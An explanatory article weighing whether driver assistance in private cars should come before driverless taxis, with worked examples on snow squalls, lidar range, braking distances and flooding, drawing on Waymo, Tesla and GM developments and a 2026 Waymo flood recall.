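# Driver assistance first or driverless cars first: the case for a human fallback in snow, roadworks and floods

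## What do "driver assistance" and "driverless" mean?

Automated driving uses sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. The public can use it in two main forms. Carmakers sell it as a feature of private cars, in which a driver stays at the wheel and takes over when the system cannot handle a situation. Taxi companies run fleets of cars with nobody at the wheel, which passengers hail through an app. Both forms are on American roads in late 2026, and both still have trouble with snow, roadworks and flooded streets.

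The case for driver assistance first is that automated driving still cannot handle snow, roadworks and floods, so it should spread first through private cars, where a person already in the driver's seat can take over. On this view, driverless taxis should follow only when the system can handle those conditions alone. The main objection is that a person who has stopped driving may be unable to take back control of a moving car in the few seconds that a sudden failure allows.

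### The terms

Engineers and regulators mostly take their vocabulary from SAE J3016, a standard first published in 2014 by SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers. It defines the "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short, as steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road from moment to moment. Choosing the destination or route is not part of the task. A car may steer and brake very well, but if it relies on a person to watch the road, that person is still the driver under the standard.

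Almost every system has an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day its makers designed it for. One feature might work only on mapped motorways, in dry weather, below a certain speed. The standard's definition, quoted in full in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), also covers geography and whether particular road features are present.

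The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over the driving task when the system fails or leaves its operating domain. Bad weather can cause either. Heavy snow on the road may put the car outside its domain, and slush across a camera lens may amount to a system failure. Brettin and colleagues explain that the standard allows a system to continue briefly when conditions change suddenly, and gives "inclement weather" and "obscured lane lines" as examples.

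Two more terms describe how a fallback happens. A takeover request is the signal, usually a chime with a light or a vibration, by which a car tells its driver to resume driving. A safe stop is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car must reach when it cannot continue. J3016 calls this a "minimal risk condition", which is a more careful term because, as Brettin and colleagues point out, a stopped car can still pose an unacceptable risk. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it. On their assumptions, stopping this way was unsafe.

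J3016 sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 gives no sustained help, Level 1 either steers or controls speed, and Level 5 would drive anywhere a person could. The debate is about Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must act when the system cannot cope.

| Level | What the car does | What the person may do | Who acts when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, driver assistance | Steers and controls speed | Must watch the road throughout | The driver, at once, with or without a warning |
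| 3, eyes-off driving | The whole driving task, in set conditions | May look away, but must stay able to respond | The driver, after a takeover request |
| 4, driverless | The whole driving task, in set conditions | May sleep, or not be in the car at all | The car, which must reach a safe stop |

The J3016 standard uses the term "automated driving system" only for Level 3 and above. A car with hands-free steering is still Level 2 if the driver has to watch the road. Some carmakers advertise "Level 2+", but J3016 has no such level.

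### One snow squall at three levels

Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway on a clear winter afternoon at 110 kilometres an hour, or about 30 metres a second. It is heading towards a snow squall, a short and violent burst of snow and wind. Within a minute, visibility drops from several kilometres to perhaps 50 metres and the lane lines disappear. Heavy snow is outside the car's operating domain.

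At Level 2 the driver's job is to watch the road the whole time, so they should see the snow squall before the car reaches it. The driver then slows down, takes the wheel and drives into the squall manually. The system may sound a warning, but the driver is responsible for acting without one. If the driver has been daydreaming, the feature may keep steering until the lane lines vanish, then drop out with the car already inside the squall at full speed.

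At Level 3 the driver may legitimately be watching a film, so the car needs degradation detection, the ability to detect when its own sensors or performance have become too poor to rely on. It then issues a takeover request and keeps driving until the driver is ready. If the driver needs ten seconds, a car at motorway speed covers 300 metres in that time. Unless its sensors detect a squall from at least that far away, the car will enter it before the driver takes over and have to drive in conditions it was not designed to handle. If the driver never responds, the last resort in J3016 is a controlled stop in the car's own path, which on a motorway in a whiteout would leave the car stationary in a live lane. J3016 classes this as "failure mitigation", separate from a safe stop.

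At Level 4 there is no takeover request, because nobody in the car has a duty to answer it. The passenger may be a child, or blind, or asleep. The car has to detect the squall, slow down and find its own way to a safe stop, ideally by leaving at an exit or pulling on to the hard shoulder. Remote staff may help, and J3016 separates remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice while its own system goes on driving, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from afar. With either, the car must still be able to stop by itself, since the connection may drop. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a remote operator guiding a car through roadworks that lie outside its operating domain. The link fails halfway, leaving the car where its own system has no reliable way to stop safely. They propose letting a car drive, with or without remote help, only where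 it can still carry out a stop of acceptable risk.

For now, the Level 4 version of the squall is hypothetical for passengers of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into an active construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*), though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

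### The level and the business are separate things

The level describes who does the driving. A company can combine it almost as it likes with a business model, which describes who owns the car and who pays for the trip, although people often speak as though Level 2 meant "private car" and Level 4 meant "taxi".

Tesla has tried several of the combinations at once. It sells private owners a feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is Level 2 despite the words "Full Self-Driving", so the owner must watch the road. Its taxi service, Robotaxi, also runs in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver supervises from inside each car because of California's rules, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The Bay Area service is therefore a taxi business that uses driver assistance. In Austin and Dallas, Tesla also operates the Cybercab, a two-seat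 taxi without a steering wheel or pedals.

Tesla also wants to sell driverless cars to private owners. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) reported Tesla's statement that customers might get Cybercabs by the end of 2026, but added that they would not be able to use them. Tesla has promised a version of FSD that needs no supervision in customers' cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Until Tesla delivers it, privately owned Teslas remain at Level 2.

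General Motors closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, now plans to start with motorways and widen the operating domain of GM's private cars until it matches that of a taxi fleet. "Ultimately, the two converge," Anderson said in an interview quoted by The Next Web's *GM says its autonomous cars will eventually be capable of running as robotaxis too*.

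A single taxi ride can involve several firms. Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge* describes cities where Waymo supplies the driving system, Jaguar the car and Uber the app. Level 4 vehicles can also carry freight. Aurora, which Anderson co-founded, runs driverless lorries between Houston and Dallas. A Level 3 taxi makes little commercial sense, because the company would still have to pay somebody to sit in the driver's seat.

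"Private cars first" combines two claims, one about who owns the car and one about having a capable person in the driver's seat. Only the second is relevant to snow. A supervised taxi in San Francisco has a human fallback, but a privately owned Cybercab would not, and its owner would be as helpless in a squall as a passenger in a driverless taxi.

### Where each stood in late 2026

GM's Super Cruise is a Level 2 feature because drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road. In April 2026 GM said that customers had driven one billion hands-free miles with it, in about 750,000 vehicles, on a network of 700,000 miles of North American roads. That is roughly 1,300 miles per vehicle over the feature's lifetime, which suggests that many owners use it only occasionally. The Next Web reported that GM plans an eyes-off, Level 3 version for the Cadillac Escalade IQ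 in 2028, although other carmakers have withdrawn Level 3 products.

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results. More than three-quarters of the new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription, and the feature was available in nine European Union countries, where it had over 100,000 users.

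Waymo is the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). By November it was in 15 cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and Nusca put the number of rides at more than half a million a week. The number of cities had more than doubled, while rides had grown by about a quarter. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), which is around seven in ten of the national figure.

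Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that the company was aiming for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The report came out about three weeks before California banned Waymo from its freeways in November. Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide in May, after similar incidents, and began to bring them back only in late July, according to Nusca. The November pause does not affect most of Waymo's markets, because only five of them (the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin) had freeway service, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

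Tesla's Robotaxi service is smaller and harder to measure. It began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. By November 2026 it served eight cities in Texas and Florida as well as the Bay Area, and a crowd-sourced count put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles at the start of December. On 2 December Tesla announced that the service had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included miles with a supervisor on board. It may have, because Tesla had reported just under 2 million driverless miles at the end of September, and the driverless total would have had to grow by about a fifth every week for nine weeks to reach 10 million. Tesla did report double-digit weekly growth, so this is possible, though very fast.

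The Cybercab entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified a car with no manual controls. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles. Service began in Dallas in November, and Tesla plans to start it in Miami on 10 December.

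Super Cruise and FSD (Supervised) together come to about 2.5 million cars and subscriptions, compared with some 5,300 taxis at Waymo and Tesla. The dates and units do not quite match, but that hardly matters when the ratio is nearly five hundred to one. By number of vehicles, driver assistance already came first. It is still an open question whether it should have, and whether regulators and companies should hold driverless fleets back until they can cope with a squall.

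## Why put automation in private cars first?

Carmakers could have built a lead of nearly five hundred to one for purely commercial reasons. The argument that private cars ought to come first has five premises:

1. Snow, roadworks and standing water are rare on most journeys, but nobody who drives all year can avoid them.
2. The owner of a private car is already in the driver's seat and knows how to drive.
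3. When the feature switches off, an ordinary car remains, and the owner can finish the journey in it.
4. A carmaker that relies on owners needs no depots, remote staff or recovery crews.
5. Each software release can widen the operating domain, until the car needs no driver.

The claims about a capable owner and an ordinary car concern safety, and the claim about depots and staff concerns cost. The rarity of hard conditions affects both safety and cost, because it determines how often driverless cars get stuck and how many people a taxi company must employ to deal with stuck cars. The claim about software releases is a prediction that cars that start with a human fallback will eventually stop needing one.

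The safety premises are most convincing before a journey starts. An owner who wakes up to fifteen centimetres of snow can leave the feature off and drive to work, while a driverless taxi company that suspends its service leaves its customers to find another way. The owner takes over while the car is parked, with no time pressure, whereas a handover in motion, as in the snow squall, depends on how ready the driver is.

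### General Motors changes course

GM tried driverless taxis first. It bought Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it, then withdrew its funding in December 2024, the year after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*, Panday (2024) reported the reasons three executives gave on a call with investors. David Richardson, the head of software and services engineering, wanted GM's and Cruise's engineers to work together "without the complexity of building and operating a robotaxi business". Mary Barra, the chief executive, cited the time and expense of expanding a taxi business in an increasingly competitive market. Paul Jacobson, the finance chief, expected to save more than $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion GM was spending each year.

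These reasons concern cost and focus, and none of the remarks Panday quotes mentions snow or the value of having a person in the car. In an interview with Fortune, *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars* (2026), Barra gave two more reasons: GM does not run bus or taxi fleets, and Cruise was "a generation behind on technology". Being a generation behind is a good reason to leave a market, but it does not show that taxis are the wrong place to start.

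GM's motorway-first plan extends automation to main roads next and city centres last. Transport Topics' *GM Plans Autonomous SUV for 2028* reports that the first eyes-off model, the Escalade IQ, will disengage the feature on local roads. In October 2026 GM said it would extend eyes-off driving to its pickups and other large SUVs, without giving a date. Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme, joined GM in May 2025. According to The Next Web, GM has also rehired about 100 former Cruise employees.

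*Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM* (Harber, 2026), a profile of the product manager John Kaychi, lists bad weather and sudden road changes among the situations that GM is preparing for. To handle them, GM validates each type of driving before moving on to the next.

GM also has a strong financial reason to move beyond Super Cruise. *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites PwC estimates that carmakers earn margins of about 10% on vehicles and as much as 30% to 40% on software services. In *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026), Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, says customers will pay more readily once they no longer have to watch the road, because the feature then gives them time back.

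This is in tension with the safety argument, because the most reliable human fallback is a driver who is already watching the road, but the product customers most want to buy lets the driver stop watching. GM is aware of the problem. St. John and Householder describe a simulator in which volunteers play the phone game Candy Crush while researchers measure how long they need to take full control of the car.

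### Jumping and flying

Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project (later Waymo), gave the best-known version of the opposing case in *How a driverless car sees the road* (2015). He compared hoping that driver assistance would gradually turn into self-driving to hoping that enough practice at jumping would lead to flight. He later founded Aurora with Anderson, the leading advocate of starting with driver assistance.

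Urmson's first reason was that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves, which he concluded from a 2013 trial. Google lent its cars to 100 employees who did not work on the project, gave them two hours of training and told them to pay attention. They loved the cars, but one man, travelling at 65 miles an hour on a freeway, turned round to search his backpack for a laptop and cable to charge his phone. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, a research brief for an MIT task force, add that another driver in the trials slept for 27 minutes at 60 miles an hour.

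Those alarming stories come from one trial of an early prototype. Leonard and colleagues point out that the company never tried to develop an interface that would hold drivers' attention. They recommend cameras that track the driver's gaze and cite Super Cruise as a successful example of driver monitoring. The trial is good evidence about unmonitored drivers but weaker evidence about monitored ones.

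Urmson's second reason was how often the machine has to be right. He estimated that American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, so an emergency braking system has to act correctly about once in that distance. A self-driving car makes around ten decisions a second, or 1,000 a mile, which comes to 100 million over the same distance. Urmson called this a gap of eight orders of magnitude.

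The comparison to jumping and flying suited the driver assistance of 2015 better than today's. Super Cruise and FSD steer and control speed continuously, so they already make decisions at roughly the rate a driverless car does. A driverless car has to make fewer bad decisions, though, because it has no watching driver to correct them before they cause a crash, as a Level 2 car does. That gap is also large, but improving software can narrow it gradually, so the comparison fits poorly.

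His third reason was that self-driving cars can handle uncertainty better. When a pedestrian might step into the road, a driver assistance system of the kind he described cannot brake, because drivers will not accept a car that stops for no visible reason. A self-driving car can slow down and check again. Here too, a driver assistance feature that controls speed throughout the journey can slow down much as a driverless car would.

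An undated essay on the website Driverless Future more plausibly places the jump in capability between Level 2 and Level 3, when the driver may look away. A system that people trust to drive continuously must handle everything that arises suddenly, because it can hand back control only for what it can foresee minutes ahead, such as the end of a motorway section. It could hand back control before a snowstorm forecast an hour ahead, but not before a flooded dip just beyond a bend. GM plans to move from Level 2 to Level 3 in 2028.

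John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, made the same general point about Tesla in 2021, calling it a "misconception" that a company could keep developing driver assistance until it became fully autonomous (The Star, *Tesla's Autopilot won't achieve full autonomy, Waymo CEO says*). Urmson and Krafcik both had a commercial interest in the driverless route, just as GM has one in selling cars.

Urmson said that driver assistance could "save a lot of lives in the interim", and estimated that braking systems that prevented half of the crashes human drivers fail to avoid would mean 17,000 fewer American deaths a year. But he objected that it would never help a blind man he introduced as Steve, for whom a 30-minute drive to work becomes a two-hour journey by public transport and lifts from friends. Steve cannot take over from the car, and neither can children or anyone too frail, tired or drunk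 to drive.

### Expensive sensors and easy places

Private cars look cheaper to automate than taxis if one counts only equipment and staff. Leonard and colleagues reported that suppliers were promising Level 2 systems for less than $1,000, while the sensors and computers for Level 4 were much more complex and sold in much smaller numbers. They also counted the cost of remote supervisors, and cited a San Francisco case study in which driverless taxis struggled to compete with private car ownership after supervision, licensing, insurance and maintenance were included. Waymo's growth since then does not refute that study, because a company can expand while losing money on each ride.

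However, a taxi fleet can spread the cost of expensive sensors over far more miles, and Leonard and colleagues considered sharing essential to the economics of Level 4. Waymo provides half a million rides a week with roughly 4,000 cars, or about 125 rides per car. If each ride were ten miles long, a car would carry passengers for some 65,000 miles a year, compared with the 12,000 miles a typical private owner drives. If the sensors cost $20,000 and lasted five years, they would add about 33 cents to each mile in the private car and 6 cents in the taxi.

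Rashed Haq, GM's vice president for vehicle autonomy, argues in *Building the driver of the future* (2026) that some of the sensors, computers and software in hands-free cars can also serve higher levels of automation, so building them for millions of vehicles lowers the cost for everyone. The case for starting with driverless cars also relies on economies of scale, but from driving each car many miles rather than building many cars. The outcome depends on how fast sensor prices fall.

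Fleets can also choose where to begin. Waymo first ran driverless cars over a large area in Chandler, Arizona, where the weather is mostly dry. By October 2025 it was handling rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures and working towards snow, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. A carmaker has less freedom, because it can limit a feature to mapped motorways, as GM does, but cannot stop a customer in Minnesota from driving in winter.

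Motorways may be a harder place for GM to start than they appear. They are more predictable than city streets, but Leonard and colleagues suggest that rare events are harder to handle at speed, because the car has less time to react, its sensors cannot see far enough ahead and a collision releases more energy. For that reason, they expected Level 3 to stay at low speeds. GM is counting on its sensors being good enough for motorway speeds.

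The MIT brief partly supports both sides. It recommended technology that augments human drivers over technology that replaces them, and predicted that widespread driverless cars would take at least a decade, with longer waits in winter climates. But it also predicted that Level 4 would arrive first in shared vehicles within limited areas, with human drivers serving the trips that bad weather ruled out. In early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, of which perhaps 50 to 200 had no backup driver. It has since grown to half a million a week, faster than most readers of the brief would have guessed, though the growth is still concentrated in places where snow is rare.

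### Do supervised miles teach a car to drive alone?

The prediction that each release will widen the operating domain relies heavily on data from owners. Haq contrasted the few million miles a year that a small autonomous fleet might drive with the hundreds of millions that Super Cruise owners had already covered. The contrast is fair for a small fleet, but Waymo's fleet is no longer small. Even if its rides averaged only two miles, they would add up to more than 50 million miles a year, and Kothari puts its total above 200 million.

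Tesla's cars have done far more supervised driving than GM's. In a January 2026 post quoted by CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of "training data". Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reported that Tesla's supervised fleet passed that mark in May and was adding about 29 million miles a day.

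Owners still had to watch the road afterwards. In October, Tesla gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date for the unsupervised version it has promised owners (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Owners will first have to add their cars to the Tesla-managed Robotaxi fleet, and the cars will drive alone only inside Robotaxi zones, most of which cover small parts of cities and largely avoid highways. If Tesla keeps up its spring pace, its cars will have driven about 20 billion supervised miles by then, twice Musk's figure.

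Musk had said that 10 billion miles were necessary, not that they would be enough. The miles have still been of some use, because Tesla's driverless taxis run a version of the software that was trained on them. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla's AI chief said those taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a supervisor and with "zero notable incidents". At Urmson's rate, human drivers would have made about four crash-causing mistakes over that distance. The result is encouraging, but it depends on what counts as notable, and the distance is much too short to show how the taxis handle rare conditions.

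Still, Waymo has built a much larger driverless service than Tesla has, with about a fiftieth of the mileage. Its cars carry lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and rely on detailed maps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data. But it does show that not every company needs billions of supervised miles.

A supervised mile probably teaches engineers less than a driverless one. Owners tend to use the feature in easy conditions and switch it off when the weather turns, so the recordings contain relatively little automated driving in snow. A car can keep recording while its owner drives, but this shows what a person would do and doesn't test the system. When a driver intervenes, engineers never see whether the car would have recovered by itself. GM's claim of 545 million Super Cruise miles with no reported crash attributed to the technology (Ali, 2025, *GM's path to full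 autonomy*) is evidence that the car and driver are safe together, but it is little evidence of how safe the software would be alone.

In the same article, Aamir Ali, a product manager at GM, concedes the more basic problem that road driving "rarely reveals rare edge cases" and that even millions of miles cannot supply enough dangerous events to train and test a system with high statistical confidence. GM therefore relies on simulation, in which engineers can replay a real event, add fog to it or invent a new one. Haq says GM simulates about 100 years of human driving every day. GM also collects data with hundreds of dedicated vehicles, which carry sensors intended for the future production car.

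Simulation helps GM, but it also weakens the case that private cars must come first, because taxi companies can simulate too. Google was already running three million simulated miles a day in 2015. A million owners are most useful for finding unusual situations to simulate, but their driving does little to prove that the car can manage without them.

### What rarity means for a fleet and for an owner

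How often a car meets hard conditions makes a large difference, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a car meets a condition it cannot handle once every 1,000 miles, and then suppose the rate falls to once every 100,000 miles. The calculation also assumes a ten-mile ride and an annual mileage for the owner, and all of these figures are invented.

| Rate of hard conditions | Ten-mile rides that meet one | Fleet giving 500,000 rides a week | Owner driving 12,000 miles a year |
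|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 5,000 a week | One a month |
| Once per 100,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 50 a week | One in about eight years |

At the higher rate, a taxi somewhere gets into trouble every two minutes. If each case takes half an hour of somebody's time, the company needs more than 60 full-time staff to clear them, and 5,000 groups of passengers have a bad journey each week. The owner of a private car only has to drive a few miles once a month. The argument for putting automation in private cars first is most persuasive in this situation.

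At the lower rate, the fleet's problem has almost disappeared. Fifty cases a week take 25 hours of work, although the company still needs people on call in every city. The feature in private cars has improved just as much, but many owners will sell the car before they ever have to take over, and those who do have to take over will be out of practice.

That does not automatically make the owner less safe. Owners of Teslas with FSD were driving 29 million supervised miles a day in the spring, which would mean 29,000 hard conditions a day at the higher rate and 290 at the lower one. If drivers mishandled one in 1,000 of the frequent cases and one in 100 of the rare ones, the number of mishandled cases would fall from 29 a day to about three. Drivers would have to become a hundred times worse to cancel out the improvement. Urmson was right that better technology can make drivers less reliable,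 but whether this outweighs the gain depends on how much less reliable they become. A driverless fleet avoids this loss because it does not rely on drivers.

A fleet that averages 50 cases a week might meet most of its 2,600 annual cases in a few days of snow, when every car in a city needs help at once. A company can prepare by keeping spare staff or by taking its cars off the road before the storm. Private cars avoid this bottleneck because each has a driver who can take over. This is probably the best argument for the human fallback, and it holds even if driverless cars become very reliable on an average day.

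Real intervention rates are hard to estimate. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes a lidar salesman whose Model 3 covered 20,000 miles without needing him to intervene. Journalists do not write about owners whose streaks ended early, and even this run is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one intervention every 6,700 miles. At that rate, the fleet in the table would need help about 750 times a week.

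## Why are snow, roadworks and floods hard for automated cars?

Many times a second, an automated car senses its surroundings, locates itself on the road, judges where it can safely go and plans a path. Snow interferes with all four steps. Floodwater mainly makes it hard to judge where the car can safely go, because the car may detect the water easily but have no way to measure its depth. Roadworks usually leave the sensors with a clear view but replace the normal layout and rules of the road with temporary ones.

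An automated car may miss a hazard, or detect it and respond badly. If it detects the hazard, it can ask for help or stop, but if it misses the hazard, it carries on at full speed without warning a remote assistant or a driver who is looking away.

### Snow

Falling snow and fog reduce the contrast in a camera's image, and a white van against a white verge may have almost no contrast left. Low sun, or its reflection off a wet road, can saturate part of the image, leaving only a bright patch. Teslas using FSD, which relies on cameras, have crashed in glare, fog and airborne dust.

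Lidar supplies its own light, but that light has to cross the snow twice. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its intensity. In the earlier example of a snow squall with 50 metres of visibility, a laser pulse that travels to a stopped car 50 metres away and back returns with 5% of 5%, or one four-hundredth, of the strength it would have in clear air. Echoes also weaken with the square of the distance in any weather. Together, these effects mean that a lidar that can just detect a dark car 200 metres away on a clear day would detect it at about 31 metres in the squall. This is a rough estimate, because it treats the snow as fog of the same visibility. Flakes close to the car also send back echoes, which software has to filter out, and the spray behind a lorry can look like a solid object.

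Radar does much better, because its longer waves lose little strength over the distances that matter to a car. However, it gives a coarse picture. It can measure the distance and speed of a large object, but it cannot find a painted line, and wet slush on its cover can block it. Waymo combines all three kinds of sensor and keeps them clear with heating elements and automatic cleaning.

The loss of range matters more in snow because the car also needs more room to stop. Braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the product of the friction coefficient and gravitational acceleration. The figures below use typical friction values and leave out reaction time.

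| Surface (friction) | Braking distance from 40 mph | Braking distance from 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt (0.7) | 23 m | 68 m |
| Packed snow (0.2) | 81 m | 238 m |
| Ice (0.1) | 163 m | 476 m |

A car on packed snow can stop within 31 metres only if it is travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour or less. Slowing to that speed on a motorway risks a collision from behind. A human driver faces the same friction and has only a slightly better view, because light from the car ahead crosses the snow once instead of twice.

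Snow also makes it hard for a car to locate itself. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, and a traffic lane is only about three and a half metres wide, so Waymo's cars compare what their sensors detect with a detailed stored map. Snow hides the lines and kerbs they would use for this, and ploughs leave banks that resemble kerbs in the wrong places. Even a car that knows its exact position may be badly placed on the road, because drivers in snow follow the ruts left by earlier cars, which can cross the painted lanes. In its October 2025 account of its winter programme, Waymo said that for this reason its cars take cues from other road users as well as from their own sensors.

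The car must also estimate how much grip it has. Waymo said its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, and that a car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. But clear ice can look much like wet asphalt, so the first reliable sign may be a slipping wheel, when the car is already on the ice. Waymo's cars share information about road conditions with others in the same city, which may give later cars some warning.

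By then Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It had also practised losing traction on ice at closed test sites, and simulated rare events such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans the previous winter. That is enough to train software on many kinds of winter road, but too little to show that the cars are safer than people in snow, because at Urmson's rate human drivers would average less than one crash-causing mistake over that distance.

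Waymo announced driverless rides in Denver in July 2026 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*) and opened the service to the public in September. The winter of 2026–27 is therefore the first in which the public can hail a Waymo in a city that regularly gets heavy snow.

A company can operate in a snowy city without carrying passengers while it snows. In its account, Waymo promised "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate", which would allow it to suspend the service during a storm. Snow in Denver often melts within days, so a company could stop driving in the worst conditions and still run for most of the winter. At the start of December 2026 it was unclear whether Waymo or any rival was carrying passengers through falling snow with nobody at the wheel.

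In Toronto, where Waymo also plans to operate, it will be less able to wait for a thaw. Experts quoted in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) thought the problems of snow could be overcome, but that Waymo would need more training data and time.

### Floods

Still water is hard for sensors to detect because it reflects like a mirror. A lidar pulse that hits it at a shallow angle mostly bounces away from the car, so a pool may appear as a gap in the data. A camera may record the reflected sky. Ripples, spray and half-submerged kerbs help to reveal the water, and a well-equipped car can often detect that a road is wet or flooded.

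Depth is harder to judge, since muddy water hides the road. A few centimetres are harmless, but as the water rises, a car loses grip and eventually floats. The underside of a typical car covers about eight square metres, so every ten centimetres the water rises above that level supports about 800 kilograms. A two-tonne car, treated as a sealed box with 15 centimetres of ground clearance, would float in about 40 centimetres of water. A current could push it sideways well before that.

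A car can work out how deep a flood is if it has a detailed map of the road's height and can find the water's edge. The depth at the lowest point of the road is the difference in height between that point and the edge. In an underpass where the road falls one metre in every 20, water that starts ten metres before the lowest point is half a metre deep there. The method fails if the flood has washed part of the road away, and it does not measure how fast the water is moving.

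On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected water it might be unable to cross and had "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood then swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026).

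The San Antonio car had detected the hazard and responded badly. Waymo described the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to "slow but not stop" for a flooded lane that might be impassable. It gave the regulator no underlying cause. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributed the failure to software with no rule that forced a stop for water, but this was its own interpretation. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and stopping on a 40 mph road can cause a collision, so the software may have struck the wrong balance between the risk of entering deep water and the risk of a crash.

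Waymo restricted its cars the same day. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems that could drive without a person. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This made cars less likely to meet deep water, but Waymo was still developing the final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report because it had not described a final remedy. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

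The interim remedy had been in place for a month when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour of 20 May. AJC (2026), the website of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, told the story of one of its videographers, Rachael Knudsen, whose 20-minute commute by Waymo took two and a half hours. The car got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
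- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt, and eventually got out by itself.
- Under a bridge it took the right-hand lane, which held more water, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through more easily. An agent reversed it out again.

The second of these looks like a different failure from San Antonio. The San Antonio car slowed for the water, but Knudsen's apparently did not, which suggests that it either missed the flood or took it for a shallow one. At the bridge, a human driver would probably have followed the cars that were getting through. The church car park is the most worrying of the three for a driverless service, because the car chose a flooded place when it was trying to stop safely.

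Waymo said the flooding began before any official flash flood advisory was issued. The company does not rely on advisories alone, but its explanation shows how limits based on weather can fail when conditions change before a warning comes. Such limits would also not help with flooding from a burst water main. AJC asked how a car would respond to that kind of flooding, and Waymo did not answer.

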